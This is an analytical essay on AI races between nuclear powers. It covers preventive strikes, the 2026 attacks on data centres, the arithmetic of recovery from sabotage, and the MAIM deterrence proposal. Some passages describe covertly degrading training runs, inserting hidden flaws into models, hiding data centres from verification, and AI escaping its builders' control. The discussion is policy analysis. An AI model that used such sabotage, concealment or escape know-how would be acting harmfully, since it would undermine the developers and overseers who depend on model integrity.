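The answer depends largely on whether AI could give a state a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear-armed rival. In *the free world must prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner asserts that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage. Jim Mitre of RAND was more tentative, telling the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2025 that AGI might lead to the "sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon" (The Washington Times, 2025).

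Fearon doubts that AGI could provide such a weapon. In his essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI will not enable a state to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a single attack or build a perfect defence against them, because both tasks are extremely complex and nobody could test either under real conditions. The rival could also use decoys, move its forces at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or find other ways to deliver its weapons.

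A disarming attack is demanding because small chances of failure add up across many targets. Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers and its enemy has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is only about 37 per cent. Even at 99.9 per cent per launcher, there would be nearly a one in ten chance that at least one survived. The attacker also could not rehearse the attack to check its estimates.

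The assumption of independence matters here because an AI system that found a flaw in the rival's command network might disable all 100 launchers at once. A good missile defence could also deal with a few survivors. Fearon would presumably answer that the attacker still could not know beforehand that the flaw was real or that the defence would work. This seems persuasive for an AI somewhat better than today's. It is harder to be sure about a superintelligence, since we would be predicting the limits of something far more capable than we are.

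Nuclear weapons do not protect everything a state values. Fearon thinks that even a state with huge economic and conventional military advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, but it could still take the rival's markets, win over its allies and get its way in distant disputes. A nuclear-armed state therefore has reason to fear falling behind in AI, though its survival is probably not at stake. If its leaders see it that way, they expect a much smaller shift in power than if they feared for its survival, and have much less reason to risk a nuclear war.

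Fearon worries more that AGI will help individuals and small groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons, or undermine social cohesion through mass subversion. Attacking a rival's leading laboratory would do little to reduce these dangers if the tools had already spread.

### What if leaders only believe in a decisive advantage?

Even if Fearon is right about the technology, leaders may not believe him. Karl Mueller, another contributor, argues that fear of a disarming strike could lead a state to attack even if such a strike is not technically feasible. Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thought its rival was close to neutralising its nuclear forces. LawAI expects countries to take great risks to keep their ability to threaten a nuclear strike if AGI puts it in doubt.

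Rendall and colleagues describe how a race could make such fears more dangerous. Military AI may leave less time for decisions in a crisis, and a weaker state that is losing ground may be tempted to automate its nuclear launch decisions. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. A government might also enter a crisis without knowing that a rival had already compromised its networks, so both sides could expect to win. These are mostly dangers of preemptive attack or miscalculation, but a state that expects to fall behind already has less to lose by striking.

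A RAND analysis of preventive action finds that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure to act especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger whose size and timing are unclear. Kennedy and Johnson faced less uncertainty, since they knew what a nuclear weapon could do, and they still did not attack China.

Sarah Kreps thinks the long, ambiguous period before AGI is the most dangerous, because governments may misjudge each other's progress. She suggests a faster and more transparent race could be safer. Brundage disagrees, because competitive pressure already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's proposal also depends on rivals being open with each other. A government that is ahead might not want to reveal its lead to a state that would attack because of it, and one that is behind might not want to reveal its weaknesses.

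Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Persuading leaders that AGI will transform the balance of power may make a preventive attack more likely, but keeping them ignorant of a technology that might transform it is hard to defend. Advisers might reduce the problem by telling leaders, more accurately, that AI could be extremely important but probably won't make a nuclear-armed rival helpless.

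### Racing towards a shared catastrophe

Advanced AI may also differ from the bomb because an AI that escapes its builder's control could harm everyone. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this danger will not slow the race. The title uses "preemption" in the economic sense of acting before a competitor does, so the players in the model race to deploy AGI and do not attack each other.

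Tan assumes two players who each choose when to irreversibly deploy AGI. Whoever deploys first takes nearly the whole prize if the system works, but both suffer the same catastrophe if it goes wrong. In ordinary investment theory, a larger possible loss is a reason to wait and learn more. In Tan's model, waiting doesn't protect a player, because the rival will deploy and any catastrophe will hit both of them.

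A simplified version shows how the catastrophe drops out of the decision. Let V be the value of coming first, S the value of coming second, q the probability of catastrophe and D the damage it does to each player. The gain from deploying first instead of second is

[(1 − q)V − qD] − [(1 − q)S − qD] = (1 − q)(V − S).

D does not affect how much better it is to come first than second. If V is 100, S is 0, q is one half and D is 300, coming first is worth −100 and coming second is worth −150. Coming first is better by 50, so each player hurries to deploy, although both would get 0 if neither did. If D rises to 3,000, the values fall to −1,450 and −1,500, but the difference is still 50. Tan calls the conditions under which players deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

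Under nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a state can avoid the expected retaliation by not attacking, so a worse catastrophe gives it more reason to hold back. In Tan's model, holding back does not protect a player from the catastrophe, because its rival will go ahead.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will deploy. If the rival might also hold back for good, leaving both at 0, waiting can be the better choice. The chance of this must be above one in three when D is 300, but only just over 3 per cent when D is 3,000. A larger catastrophe therefore makes waiting more attractive again when a player thinks its rival might hold back.

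Other models give more reason for such hope. As Tan describes it, RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* finds that two players can settle on safe development if the harm from losing control of AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that this result applies to the choice before a race begins, while his own model starts with the race already under way. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds risks that accumulate, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of AI to more actors, and finds that they could create conditions for rivals to cooperate on nonproliferation.

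So the models' conclusions about restraint differ mainly because of their assumptions about what each player expects the other to do. The models are therefore more useful for identifying what a government would need to know about its rival than for predicting whether a race will happen.

Tan's conclusion becomes more worrying if states can also attack. Suppose a state could permanently stop its rival at a loss to itself of 80, and then not deploy AGI either. In the example with D at 300, its payoff of −80 would be better than coming first (−100) or second (−150). With D at 3,000, the advantage of attacking would be much larger. The catastrophe no longer cancels out, because a successful attack would prevent it. The shared danger might therefore do nothing to slow a race while giving the players a stronger reason to attack each other. An attack that only delayed the rival would be worth much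 less, and the danger would motivate an attack only if leaders took the risk of losing control seriously.

### How might officials decide?

No government has yet had to decide whether to attack over advanced AI, so the closest evidence comes from simulations. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI says RAND has run hundreds of them on the arrival of advanced AI, for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. In one, "Two Moonshots," participants considered a race between American companies and China.

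RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that these participants debated how American security would suffer if China reached AGI first. They wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI gave a durable first-mover advantage, and evidently did not think the government could do so yet. In Burdette and Demelash's framework, whether AGI gives such an advantage is one of the things a leader would most need to know before attacking.

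Participants were inclined to speed up American development. When they discussed what was slowing American companies down, they often favoured more investment and looser energy regulations, and they saw opportunities to give laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. The American team in the Paris war game also stopped short of an attack.

Another RAND exercise was based on a fictional robot insurgency. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) found that participants wanted faster analysis of AI and cyber threats, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan, all before a crisis began. They were probably worried about having to improvise. Exercises provide little further evidence about whether a president would order an attack, because participants don't face the consequences of their decisions.

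Some analysts want the United States to seriously consider an attack. In an August 2026 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, Jacob Stokes raises the possibility of a "surprise technological breakthrough" in China, pointing to its progress in robotics and other AI that acts in the physical world. If such a breakthrough meant that China was about to reach AGI first, or had already done so, he writes, the United States should consider extreme measures, including military strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system. Government agencies would have to work out which facilities to hit and with which weapons, and weigh the risks.

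Stokes is advising the government to consider an attack, which is far from the government planning one. But the attack would be meant to prevent a Chinese lead, and Burdette and Demelash think an attack of that kind is less likely than one to preserve a monopoly. The target would also be a nuclear power. If Chinese planners take the idea seriously, they have a reason to hide and disperse their data centres, which would make it harder for Washington to tell how close China was.

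## Could an AI programme be stopped by force or sabotage?

Stokes's suggestion that the United States consider bombing Chinese data centres assumes that destroying them would stop China's AI programme. Nobody has tested this on a leading AI developer. But Iran, Russia and Ukraine all attacked commercial data centres in 2026, and those attacks give some idea of what a strike can destroy and how quickly the owner can recover.

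### The data-centre strikes of 2026

On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing to other companies, and damaged a third in Bahrain. These were wartime attacks, not attempts to stop a breakthrough in AI. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they wanted to identify the centres' role in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities, according to Millennium Post's *Future of Warfare*.

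Iranian drones put two of Amazon's three Emirati "availability zones" out of action (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*). Amazon keeps these zones apart so that one can fail without affecting the others. Fortune (2026) describes structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting. A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, which took all of Amazon's services there offline. In July Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles, but nobody could independently verify this (Altawell, 2026, *Iran's IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*).

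In September Amazon admitted that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Most customers had already restarted in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. *Cloud není připraven na válku*, on the Czech news portal volny.centrum.cz, puts Amazon's compensation to customers at $150 million by the end of April.

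Russia struck several Ukrainian data centres in September, and Ukraine retaliated in October against Yandex, a Russian technology company that develops its own AI models. Drones hit Yandex data centres at Sasovo on 8 October, Kaluga on 9 October and Vladimir on 11 October. President Zelensky called the Kaluga attack a "tit-for-tat response", according to *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026). Later that month Ukraine also hit data centres used by Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and the social network VKontakte.

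Yandex restored most of its important cloud services within days by moving them to other data centres, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Ukraine tấn công các trung tâm dữ liệu Nga*. By November it had recovered all but 2.84 per cent of customers' data. The rest was lost for good, but customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*.

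Yandex's AI research seems to have suffered more. The three sites housed its three supercomputers, whose Nvidia A100 chips Russia cannot easily replace, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. An investigation by the Russian-language outlet T-invariant, cited in UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia*, found that all three had shut down indefinitely. Soot had got into the servers, and cleaning them could take up to half a year, while replacing ruined chips could take years. These estimates are uncertain because UA.News is a Ukrainian outlet and Yandex had not disclosed the full damage in October.

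Amazon's and Yandex's customers recovered quickly, but an AI programme would probably take longer. Training a large AI model requires thousands of scarce chips that work closely together, while a bank's website can run on ordinary spare servers.

Attacks on data centres continued into December. Russia said it struck one in Dnipro on the night of 2 December because Ukraine's forces used it to process intelligence and satellite images, according to CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026). The extent of the damage was unknown.

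### What can an attacker destroy, and what can the owner replace?

Data centres are easy targets because they are large and cannot move. The Kaluga site covers 1.4 million square feet and uses 63 megawatts of power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. The largest AI projects are much bigger. A planned campus in Abu Dhabi would cover ten square miles and use 5,000 megawatts.

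The Iranian attacks have reportedly led the Emirates to reconsider that plan. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* cites people familiar with the project who expect most of it to become a network of sites spread across the country. Officials are considering putting some sites underground and the most sensitive inside mountains, and protecting the project with air defences. G42, the company leading the project, says work is progressing as planned. The sources did not know what any changes would cost or how long they would take.

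Owners can also reserve computing capacity elsewhere. A Russian attack in September destroyed a Kyiv data centre belonging to the web-hosting company MiroHost, but affected only about one in 20 of its customers. The company had reserved capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів*, a translation of an article in Scientific American.

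An owner can move work to other data centres only while they have spare capacity. After the October strikes, customers were using nearly 90 per cent of Russia's cloud resources, and Moscow had only about 50 megawatts of unused data-centre capacity, according to TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions*. That is roughly the size of the Vladimir site. President Putin ordered private data centres to reserve a tenth of their capacity for possible government use, and some companies looked for space in Kazakhstan and Belarus. A second wave of strikes can therefore do more harm than the first, because the owner may have nowhere left to move the work.

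An attacker may be able to stop a data centre by cutting its power instead of hitting the centre itself. The length of the outage depends on which equipment is damaged. The attack on Vladimir damaged electrical substations, but crews had restored about 80 per cent of the affected area's electricity by that Sunday morning, as The Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia* reports. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that some large transformers can take years to replace. A developer with its own generators would depend less on the public grid, although an attacker could hit the generators too.

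Chips may be the hardest physical part of an AI programme to replace. An American company that lost its chips could order more from its usual suppliers and wait for them, but Russia's Yandex cannot legally buy Nvidia's best chips. An attacker could also strike the factories that make the chips, but the most advanced factories are in Taiwan and supply much of the world, so the attacker might cut off its own supply too.

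Model weights are much easier to protect from bombs, because a few hard drives can hold a spare copy of even a very large model. The data permanently lost at Amazon and Yandex had no usable copy elsewhere. However, every extra copy is another that a spy could steal. The developer also needs chips to run the model, so a state whose weights survived but whose data centres were ruined could make only limited use of it.

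The algorithms, meaning the methods for training and running models, are harder still to destroy because the researchers know them. Killing enough researchers to erase that knowledge would be difficult because it is spread across several companies, and the killings of nuclear scientists did not stop Iran's programme. IAPS ranks frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers as more severe than sabotage of data centres but less severe than missile strikes. China would have a further reason to avoid assassinations if, as *Superintelligence Strategy* expects, a large fraction of the researchers on an American superintelligence project were Chinese nationals.

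AI could make knowledge less of a safeguard against attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a hypothetical laboratory that runs 10,000 copies of an AI researcher. If the laboratory lost half its chips, it would also lose half of these researchers, at least until it replaced the chips.

### How long would a strike delay an AI programme?

Suppose a developer trains a model across ten equal sites and an attacker destroys three of them. The remaining seven would need 10/7, or about 1.4, times as long to do the same training, so a six-month run would take about eight and a half months.

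The delay is shorter if the attack comes partway through training. Developers regularly save copies of a model as it trains, so a strike after three months leaves only the other three months of work to do. That work now takes about 4.3 months, so the attack delays the developer by less than six weeks. This assumes that the developer can divide the work freely among its sites. If most of the training happens at one site and the attacker hits it, the developer may have to wait until it can build or borrow another.

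Better algorithms can also make up for lost chips. Let s be the share of compute that survives, and let g be the number of times more that developers can do with the same compute after a year of improvements. After t years, the remaining compute can do s × gᵗ times as much as the whole programme could before the attack. The developer is back where it started when this equals 1, which happens after

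t = ln(1/s) / ln(g) years.

| Share of compute lost | Recovery time if algorithms improve 3 times a year | Recovery time if they improve 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4 months | 2 months |
| 50% | 8 months | 5 months |
| 80% | 18 months | 11 months |
| 90% | 25 months | 15 months |

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of nearly threefold a year. The estimate's range of five to 14 months implies yearly gains of about 1.8 to 5.3 times, so a sixfold gain would be slightly above it. The data end in 2023, and the rate may have changed since.

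If an attack destroys half of a developer's compute and the developer never replaces it, it reaches every later goal about eight months later than it otherwise would have, assuming its algorithms become three times as efficient each year. A rival whose algorithms improve at the same rate gains eight months on it. That could change who finishes first in a close race, even though the attack has not stopped either developer.

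The delay could also be longer than the table suggests, because researchers need chips to test new ideas. If losing half the compute also slowed algorithmic gains from threefold to twofold a year, recovery would take a year instead of eight months.

A developer that loses chips in an attack can keep training by taking chips away from other work. Suppose it has 100 units of compute, uses 40 to train its next model and 60 to serve customers, and then loses half of the total. If the surviving chips are suitable, it can keep training at full speed with 40 of the remaining 50 units. Its customers would get 10 units instead of 60, which would be very expensive for a company but might be acceptable to a government that thought the race was vital.

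An attacker that wants to stop a programme for years would therefore have to destroy nearly all of its compute or keep attacking as the developer rebuilds. The developer could defend itself by moving to hardened or widely distributed sites, but IAPS points out that this would take time, effort and money, which might let a rival catch up.

### Could a rival spoil the training in secret?

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes covertly degrading AI training, which might slow a developer without destroying anything. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that large training runs could be relatively easy to sabotage, but leaves open whether a state could do so repeatedly. It also warns that governments may not develop the necessary methods in time, and that outsiders would find this hard to judge because much of the information is probably classified.

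The public evidence that sabotage would work is indirect. Stuxnet and the fast16 malware make hidden damage to a training run plausible, but AI developers test their models often, and a large drop in performance would probably make them investigate.

A developer that discovers tampering in a training run can return to an earlier saved copy of the model. Suppose an attacker starts tampering on day 40 of a 100-day run and the developer notices on day 50. The developer loses ten days if it can tell when the tampering began, but it may have to start again and lose all 50 if it can't. Smaller damage might escape notice for longer, but it would leave the developer with a model nearly as good as the one it wanted.

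IAPS also describes how an attacker could insert hidden flaws into a model, or merely claim to have done so. The owner might then hesitate to use the model for military purposes, which may be the use the attacker fears most. A false claim would take little effort, but it would also prompt the developer to check its systems and improve its security. The owner might use the model anyway if it thought the claim was a bluff.

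### What can a rival see?

To time an attack well, a state has to know where a programme is and how close it is to success. The location is easier to find out, at least for the largest data centres. A hundred thousand Nvidia H100 chips, with their servers, need about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Satellites can see the power lines that supply such a site. Even if the owner buries the lines, the digging will be visible, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Chip manufacturers' sales records offer another clue, because even a secret government project has probably bought its chips through traceable suppliers.

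Iran seems to have found the Abu Dhabi campus easily. In April its armed forces published a video that threatened the project and showed a map of the site, whose location was not public. Two people familiar with the project told Reuters the map was accurate.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) judges that data centres with computing power equal to 10,000 H100 chips are mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite, but that smaller ones become intractable to detect. The research organisation Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate data centres holding about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Intelligence agencies can probably find more, since Epoch relies on public sources and concentrates on large sites. But hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, and a hidden project could be using some of them.

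A government could try to hide a large data centre underwater, but the machines there would be very difficult to repair. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an underground site would be easier to maintain, and that disguising a data centre as an ordinary industrial building would be easier still. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also finds that a well-hidden site would be hard to find using satellites and public information. A government could also spread the work over many small sites, but that could involve many people, any of whom might reveal it.

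Hiding an AI programme could become easier as technology improves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computing per watt improves by about 1.6 times a year. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 100,000 H100s and 130 megawatts to train today would need the equivalent of about 11,000 H100s in two years. Newer chips could supply this with less than 6 megawatts, in a much smaller building. The first state to reach a new capability will probably need a very large site anyway, so this matters more for those that follow. A state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI might therefore find its later challengers harder to spot.

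Even a visible data centre reveals little about what happens inside. Its power use gives a rough idea of how much computing it could do, but the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Satellites also could not detect whether the developer has a much better model than it has released, or has found a method that makes the same chips far more useful.

Spies might help a rival decide when to attack. IAPS doubts that American companies can stop China from following technical developments inside their projects, and human sources could report a model's test results. But the developers themselves may not know how close they are to a dangerous capability, so a rival with a perfect copy of their files might still not know when to attack.

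A state that planned to attack only at the last moment, as in Bas and Coe's model, could watch the rival's data centres grow without knowing whether the important step was years away or had already happened. It might attack far too early, or wait until the rival had already copied the weights.

### How do data centres compare with nuclear plants?

Like AI programmes, nuclear programmes were hard to judge from outside, as the American mistakes about China showed. But if a country lets inspectors in, they can measure how much uranium or plutonium it has and compare that with the minimum a bomb needs. Inspectors couldn't make the same comparison for AGI, because nobody knows how much compute it needs.

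| | Reactor | Enrichment plant | AI data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can measure | Fuel and plutonium | Centrifuges and enriched uranium | Chips and electricity |
| What may survive an attack | Knowledge and separated plutonium | Knowledge and enriched uranium | Knowledge and copies of the weights |
| Peaceful use | Research or electricity | Reactor fuel | Online services and commercial AI |
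| How easy it is to hide | Difficult | Easier, especially in tunnels | Difficult at the largest scale, easier for small sites |

Enriched uranium is the closest nuclear counterpart to model weights, because both can survive the destruction of the facility that produced them. Weights can be copied with almost no effort, whereas enriching more uranium takes time and centrifuges. But using weights at scale still takes a great deal of compute, so destroying data centres can limit a model's use even after it has been trained.

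Yandex was fairly similar to the nuclear programmes that strikes delayed most, because its AI supercomputers were at a few known sites and it could not easily buy new chips. But Russia was already years behind the United States and China, and the Council on Foreign Relations expects the strikes on Yandex to have a minimal effect on the global race.

An American programme with several large sites and access to new chips would be much harder to stop. A Chinese programme might be more vulnerable, since China has fewer advanced chips and American export controls restrict what it can buy. After an attack, it would still have its researchers and any weights it had copied, and might use its remaining chips for a smaller programme that was harder to find.

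## Would the threat of sabotage deter a race to superintelligence?

A government that expected its rivals to sabotage any attempt to build superintelligence might decide not to try, so the threat could matter even if nobody carried it out. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then at the data company Scale AI) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the AI superpowers are already in this position. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because each could destroy the other in return.

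### The MAIM proposal

A state that builds superintelligence could dominate its rivals if it keeps control of the AI, or endanger everyone if it loses control. Both outcomes threaten its rivals, so Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect them to disable the project before it succeeds. A state that foresees this sabotage has little reason to start such a project.

Rivals could choose from a ladder of increasingly severe actions.

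| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, spying on their devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, quietly degrading training, making chips fail more often |
| Overt cyberattack | Disabling data centres or their power plants, deleting code |
| Kinetic strike | Bombing data centres or their power plants |
| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centres at once, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

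The paper argues that kinetic strikes are probably unnecessary because hackers could do so much damage. Training runs are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, so a developer may mistake sabotage for bad luck.

The ladder counts the theft of model weights as sabotage, although theft damages nothing. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's critique, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a defender of MAIM explained that theft counts because it narrows the gap between the two states. But theft also leaves two states with the dangerous model instead of one, so it does nothing to stop someone from losing control of the model.

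Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think governments would have to work to keep this standoff stable. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against missiles, so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. MAIM would similarly require states to leave their AI projects open to attack. The paper suggests that states reach an understanding not to fortify large data centres. It estimates that underground ones would take three to five times as long to build as ordinary ones and push total spending into the hundreds of billions of dollars.

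The paper also recommends that governments tell each other which actions would provoke which response, and keep AI chips away from reckless regimes. It advises governments to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and to use inspections to tell dangerous projects from ordinary consumer services. AI systems might eventually carry out these inspections and report only whether a site complied, without revealing its secrets. The standoff is meant to last only until states can verify each other's conduct, not for decades.

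Hendrycks and his colleagues have described MAIM in different ways. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post announcing the paper, Hendrycks (2025) wrote that states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects", which describes an attack on any competitor. The paper describes only a threat, and only against dangerous projects, saying that states "may threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects for deterrence". A summary in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* includes both threats and attacks, saying that rivals would probably "threaten or employ" sabotage.

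They also differ on whether MAIM exists yet. The paper says it "already describes the strategic picture", but *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, by the same three authors in TIME, only expects it to become the default. In September, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) said that the right measures could turn states' impulse towards sabotage into a system of deterrence. This more modest claim is more plausible, because the ability to damage a rival's project does not by itself create a threat that the rival understands and believes.

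### Three premises

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at IAPS, reconstructs the argument for MAIM as three premises and estimates how likely each is to be true. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States is ahead and China threatens sabotage, though the roles could be reversed.

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 per cent).
2. If so, China takes actions that delay American AI development by at least six months (60 per cent).
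3. If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

Multiplying the probabilities of the three premises gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three hold. The second premise combines the claim that China can stop an American project with consequences it would accept and the claim that it would choose to do so.

Deterrence does not follow directly, because in this version the United States usually backs down only after China has attacked. Delaney's figures also imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States carries on anyway (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). Strict deterrence requires American leaders to foresee the attacks and decide not to race. Delaney notes that if they expected China to attack and expected to back down afterwards, their best choice might be not to race, or at least not visibly. They might therefore race in secret.

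Wildeford and Delaney dispute the first premise. They point out that China was only about six months behind when they wrote, that it might steal any model it could not build, and that its nuclear weapons would probably still deter an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a short lead could become overwhelming through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the work of developing better ones. They quote the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to show that leading companies are planning for this, and argue that governments cannot base their security on the hope that the companies are wrong.

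MAIM would work only if a recursion happened at the right speed. Delaney observes that China may not notice in time if it is too fast, and that the United States may never gain a decisive lead if it is too slow. He expects it to take months to years, which would probably leave China time to respond.

It is also unclear whether Chinese leaders would see the danger. Delaney reports that influential people in China seem more sceptical than influential Americans that language models can become superintelligent. Michael Mazarr of RAND writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that, by most accounts, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and think that spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many American security analysts already understand the stakes, and that we should assume Chinese analysts do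 too. They add that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on AI projects or prepare cyberattacks against them. They are probably right about the agencies, but agencies prepare many attacks that their leaders never order.

### Is the threat credible?

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) contains one of the first detailed critiques of MAIM. Its main objection, as Mazarr later summarised it, is that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A threat to start a nuclear war over a computing project would be hard to believe.

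Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI development is currently easy to sabotage. It depends on enormous data centres, most laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They argue that fixing all these weaknesses would take so much effort that a developer would fall behind. However, stopping a whole programme for years would take far more than interrupting a training run, which an attacker could do without hitting hundreds of sites.

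The most destructive option Delaney considers supports the RAND critics. He writes that a few nuclear explosions high above the United States could damage electronics across the country and set AI development back by years. But China would find it very hard to convince anyone that it would do this.

The risk of retaliation could also make a threat of sabotage less credible. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might therefore think an American superintelligence less dangerous than an attempt to stop it. The defender who commented on their article accepted that a state could try to escape MAIM by threatening all-out retaliation, and called this plausible but destabilising.

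A state can make its threat more believable by starting with mild actions and escalating slowly, but only while mild actions remain possible. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if covert sabotage becomes infeasible, states will be left with dangerous kinetic threats. MAIM therefore depends partly on poor security. In his announcement, Hendrycks argued that security against terrorists and insiders matters much more than security against superpowers, which he considers extremely difficult to achieve. But companies have good commercial reasons to keep foreign spies out, and if they succeed, a rival's mildest effective option may be a missile strike.

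Rehman and colleagues also call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and its rivals would be defending themselves. They expect norms to change as governments recognise the danger, and compare this to mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. That may happen, but most international lawyers do not currently accept a right of self-defence against a rival that is merely growing stronger. A state that acted before norms changed might therefore look like the aggressor to the allies whose support it needed.

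### Would losing the project be punishment enough?

A state can deter another by denial, which means convincing it that its plan will fail, or by punishment, which means threatening to make it worse off even if the plan succeeds. Sabotaging an AI project is mainly denial, and Rehman and colleagues doubt that this would deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as arguing that a state which halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys, so a state might as well continue.

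Suppose a state values success at 100 and giving up at 0, and any attempt takes 10 off its payoff. If rivals can stop the project with probability s, trying is worth 100(1 − s) − 10, so the state gives up only if s is above 0.9. If sabotage works 70 per cent of the time, trying is still worth 20, and rivals would have to threaten an additional loss of more than 20 to deter the state.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an analysis from a research institute concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, similarly argues that sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it. Delay alone may not deter a state that thinks it could win lasting dominance. Rivals might then have to threaten attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which would be much more dangerous. The top step of the MAIM ladder includes such threats.

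MIRI also draws on two tabletop exercises, in which the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both projects slowed down, but the analyst had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even kinetic strikes stop development in any of these games. This is weak evidence, as MIRI acknowledges, because there were few games and their designers had to decide how well sabotage works.

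A better argument for denial is that governments often dislike risk. A leader might refuse to spend a fortune on a project that will probably fail, even if the average return looks good. MIRI accepts this, but adds that fear of a rival's success could push the same leader to gamble.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if a state insists on racing. Rivals could reserve their severest threats for the riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion, and so push the state towards safer ones. The state would also have to divert money from research to protection. If it fortified its data centres and refused to negotiate, its rivals would have "ample confirmation" of its hostile intentions.

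The last point is the least convincing, because a state may fortify its data centres for innocent reasons. Officials in the Emirates are reportedly considering doing so after Iran's attacks. Under MAIM, a rival might treat the same precaution as evidence of a bid for dominance, which is the security dilemma that Jervis described.

### The threshold problem

Deterrence usually requires some agreement about what the other side must not do. MIRI proposes three tests for such a red line: a state cannot reach its dangerous goal without crossing it, rivals can see when the state has crossed it, and both sides can understand it clearly.

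Hendrycks proposes setting the threshold for sabotage at the point when thousands of AI systems are doing fully automated AI research. This is much clearer than a term such as AGI, but critics think it comes too late. Hendrycks and Khoja discuss an objection from David Abecassis, that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. They answer that by most projections it would take months to years, and that states could agree on an earlier threshold if necessary.

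MIRI explains why an earlier threshold is difficult to choose. A company that builds a better programming model to sell also makes it better at AI research. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they may greatly improve it after its main training. A foreign government would find this even harder to judge. It would also face "salami slicing", in which a rival advances in steps each too small to justify an attack.

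Suppose an AI programme automates 30 per cent of its research this year, 45 per cent next year and 60 per cent the year after. A rival that had tolerated the earlier increases would find it hard to explain why the next one was worth a war. If the rival announced a limit of 50 per cent, it would need a way to measure the share that was acceptable to both sides, and the developer might well stop at 49 per cent.

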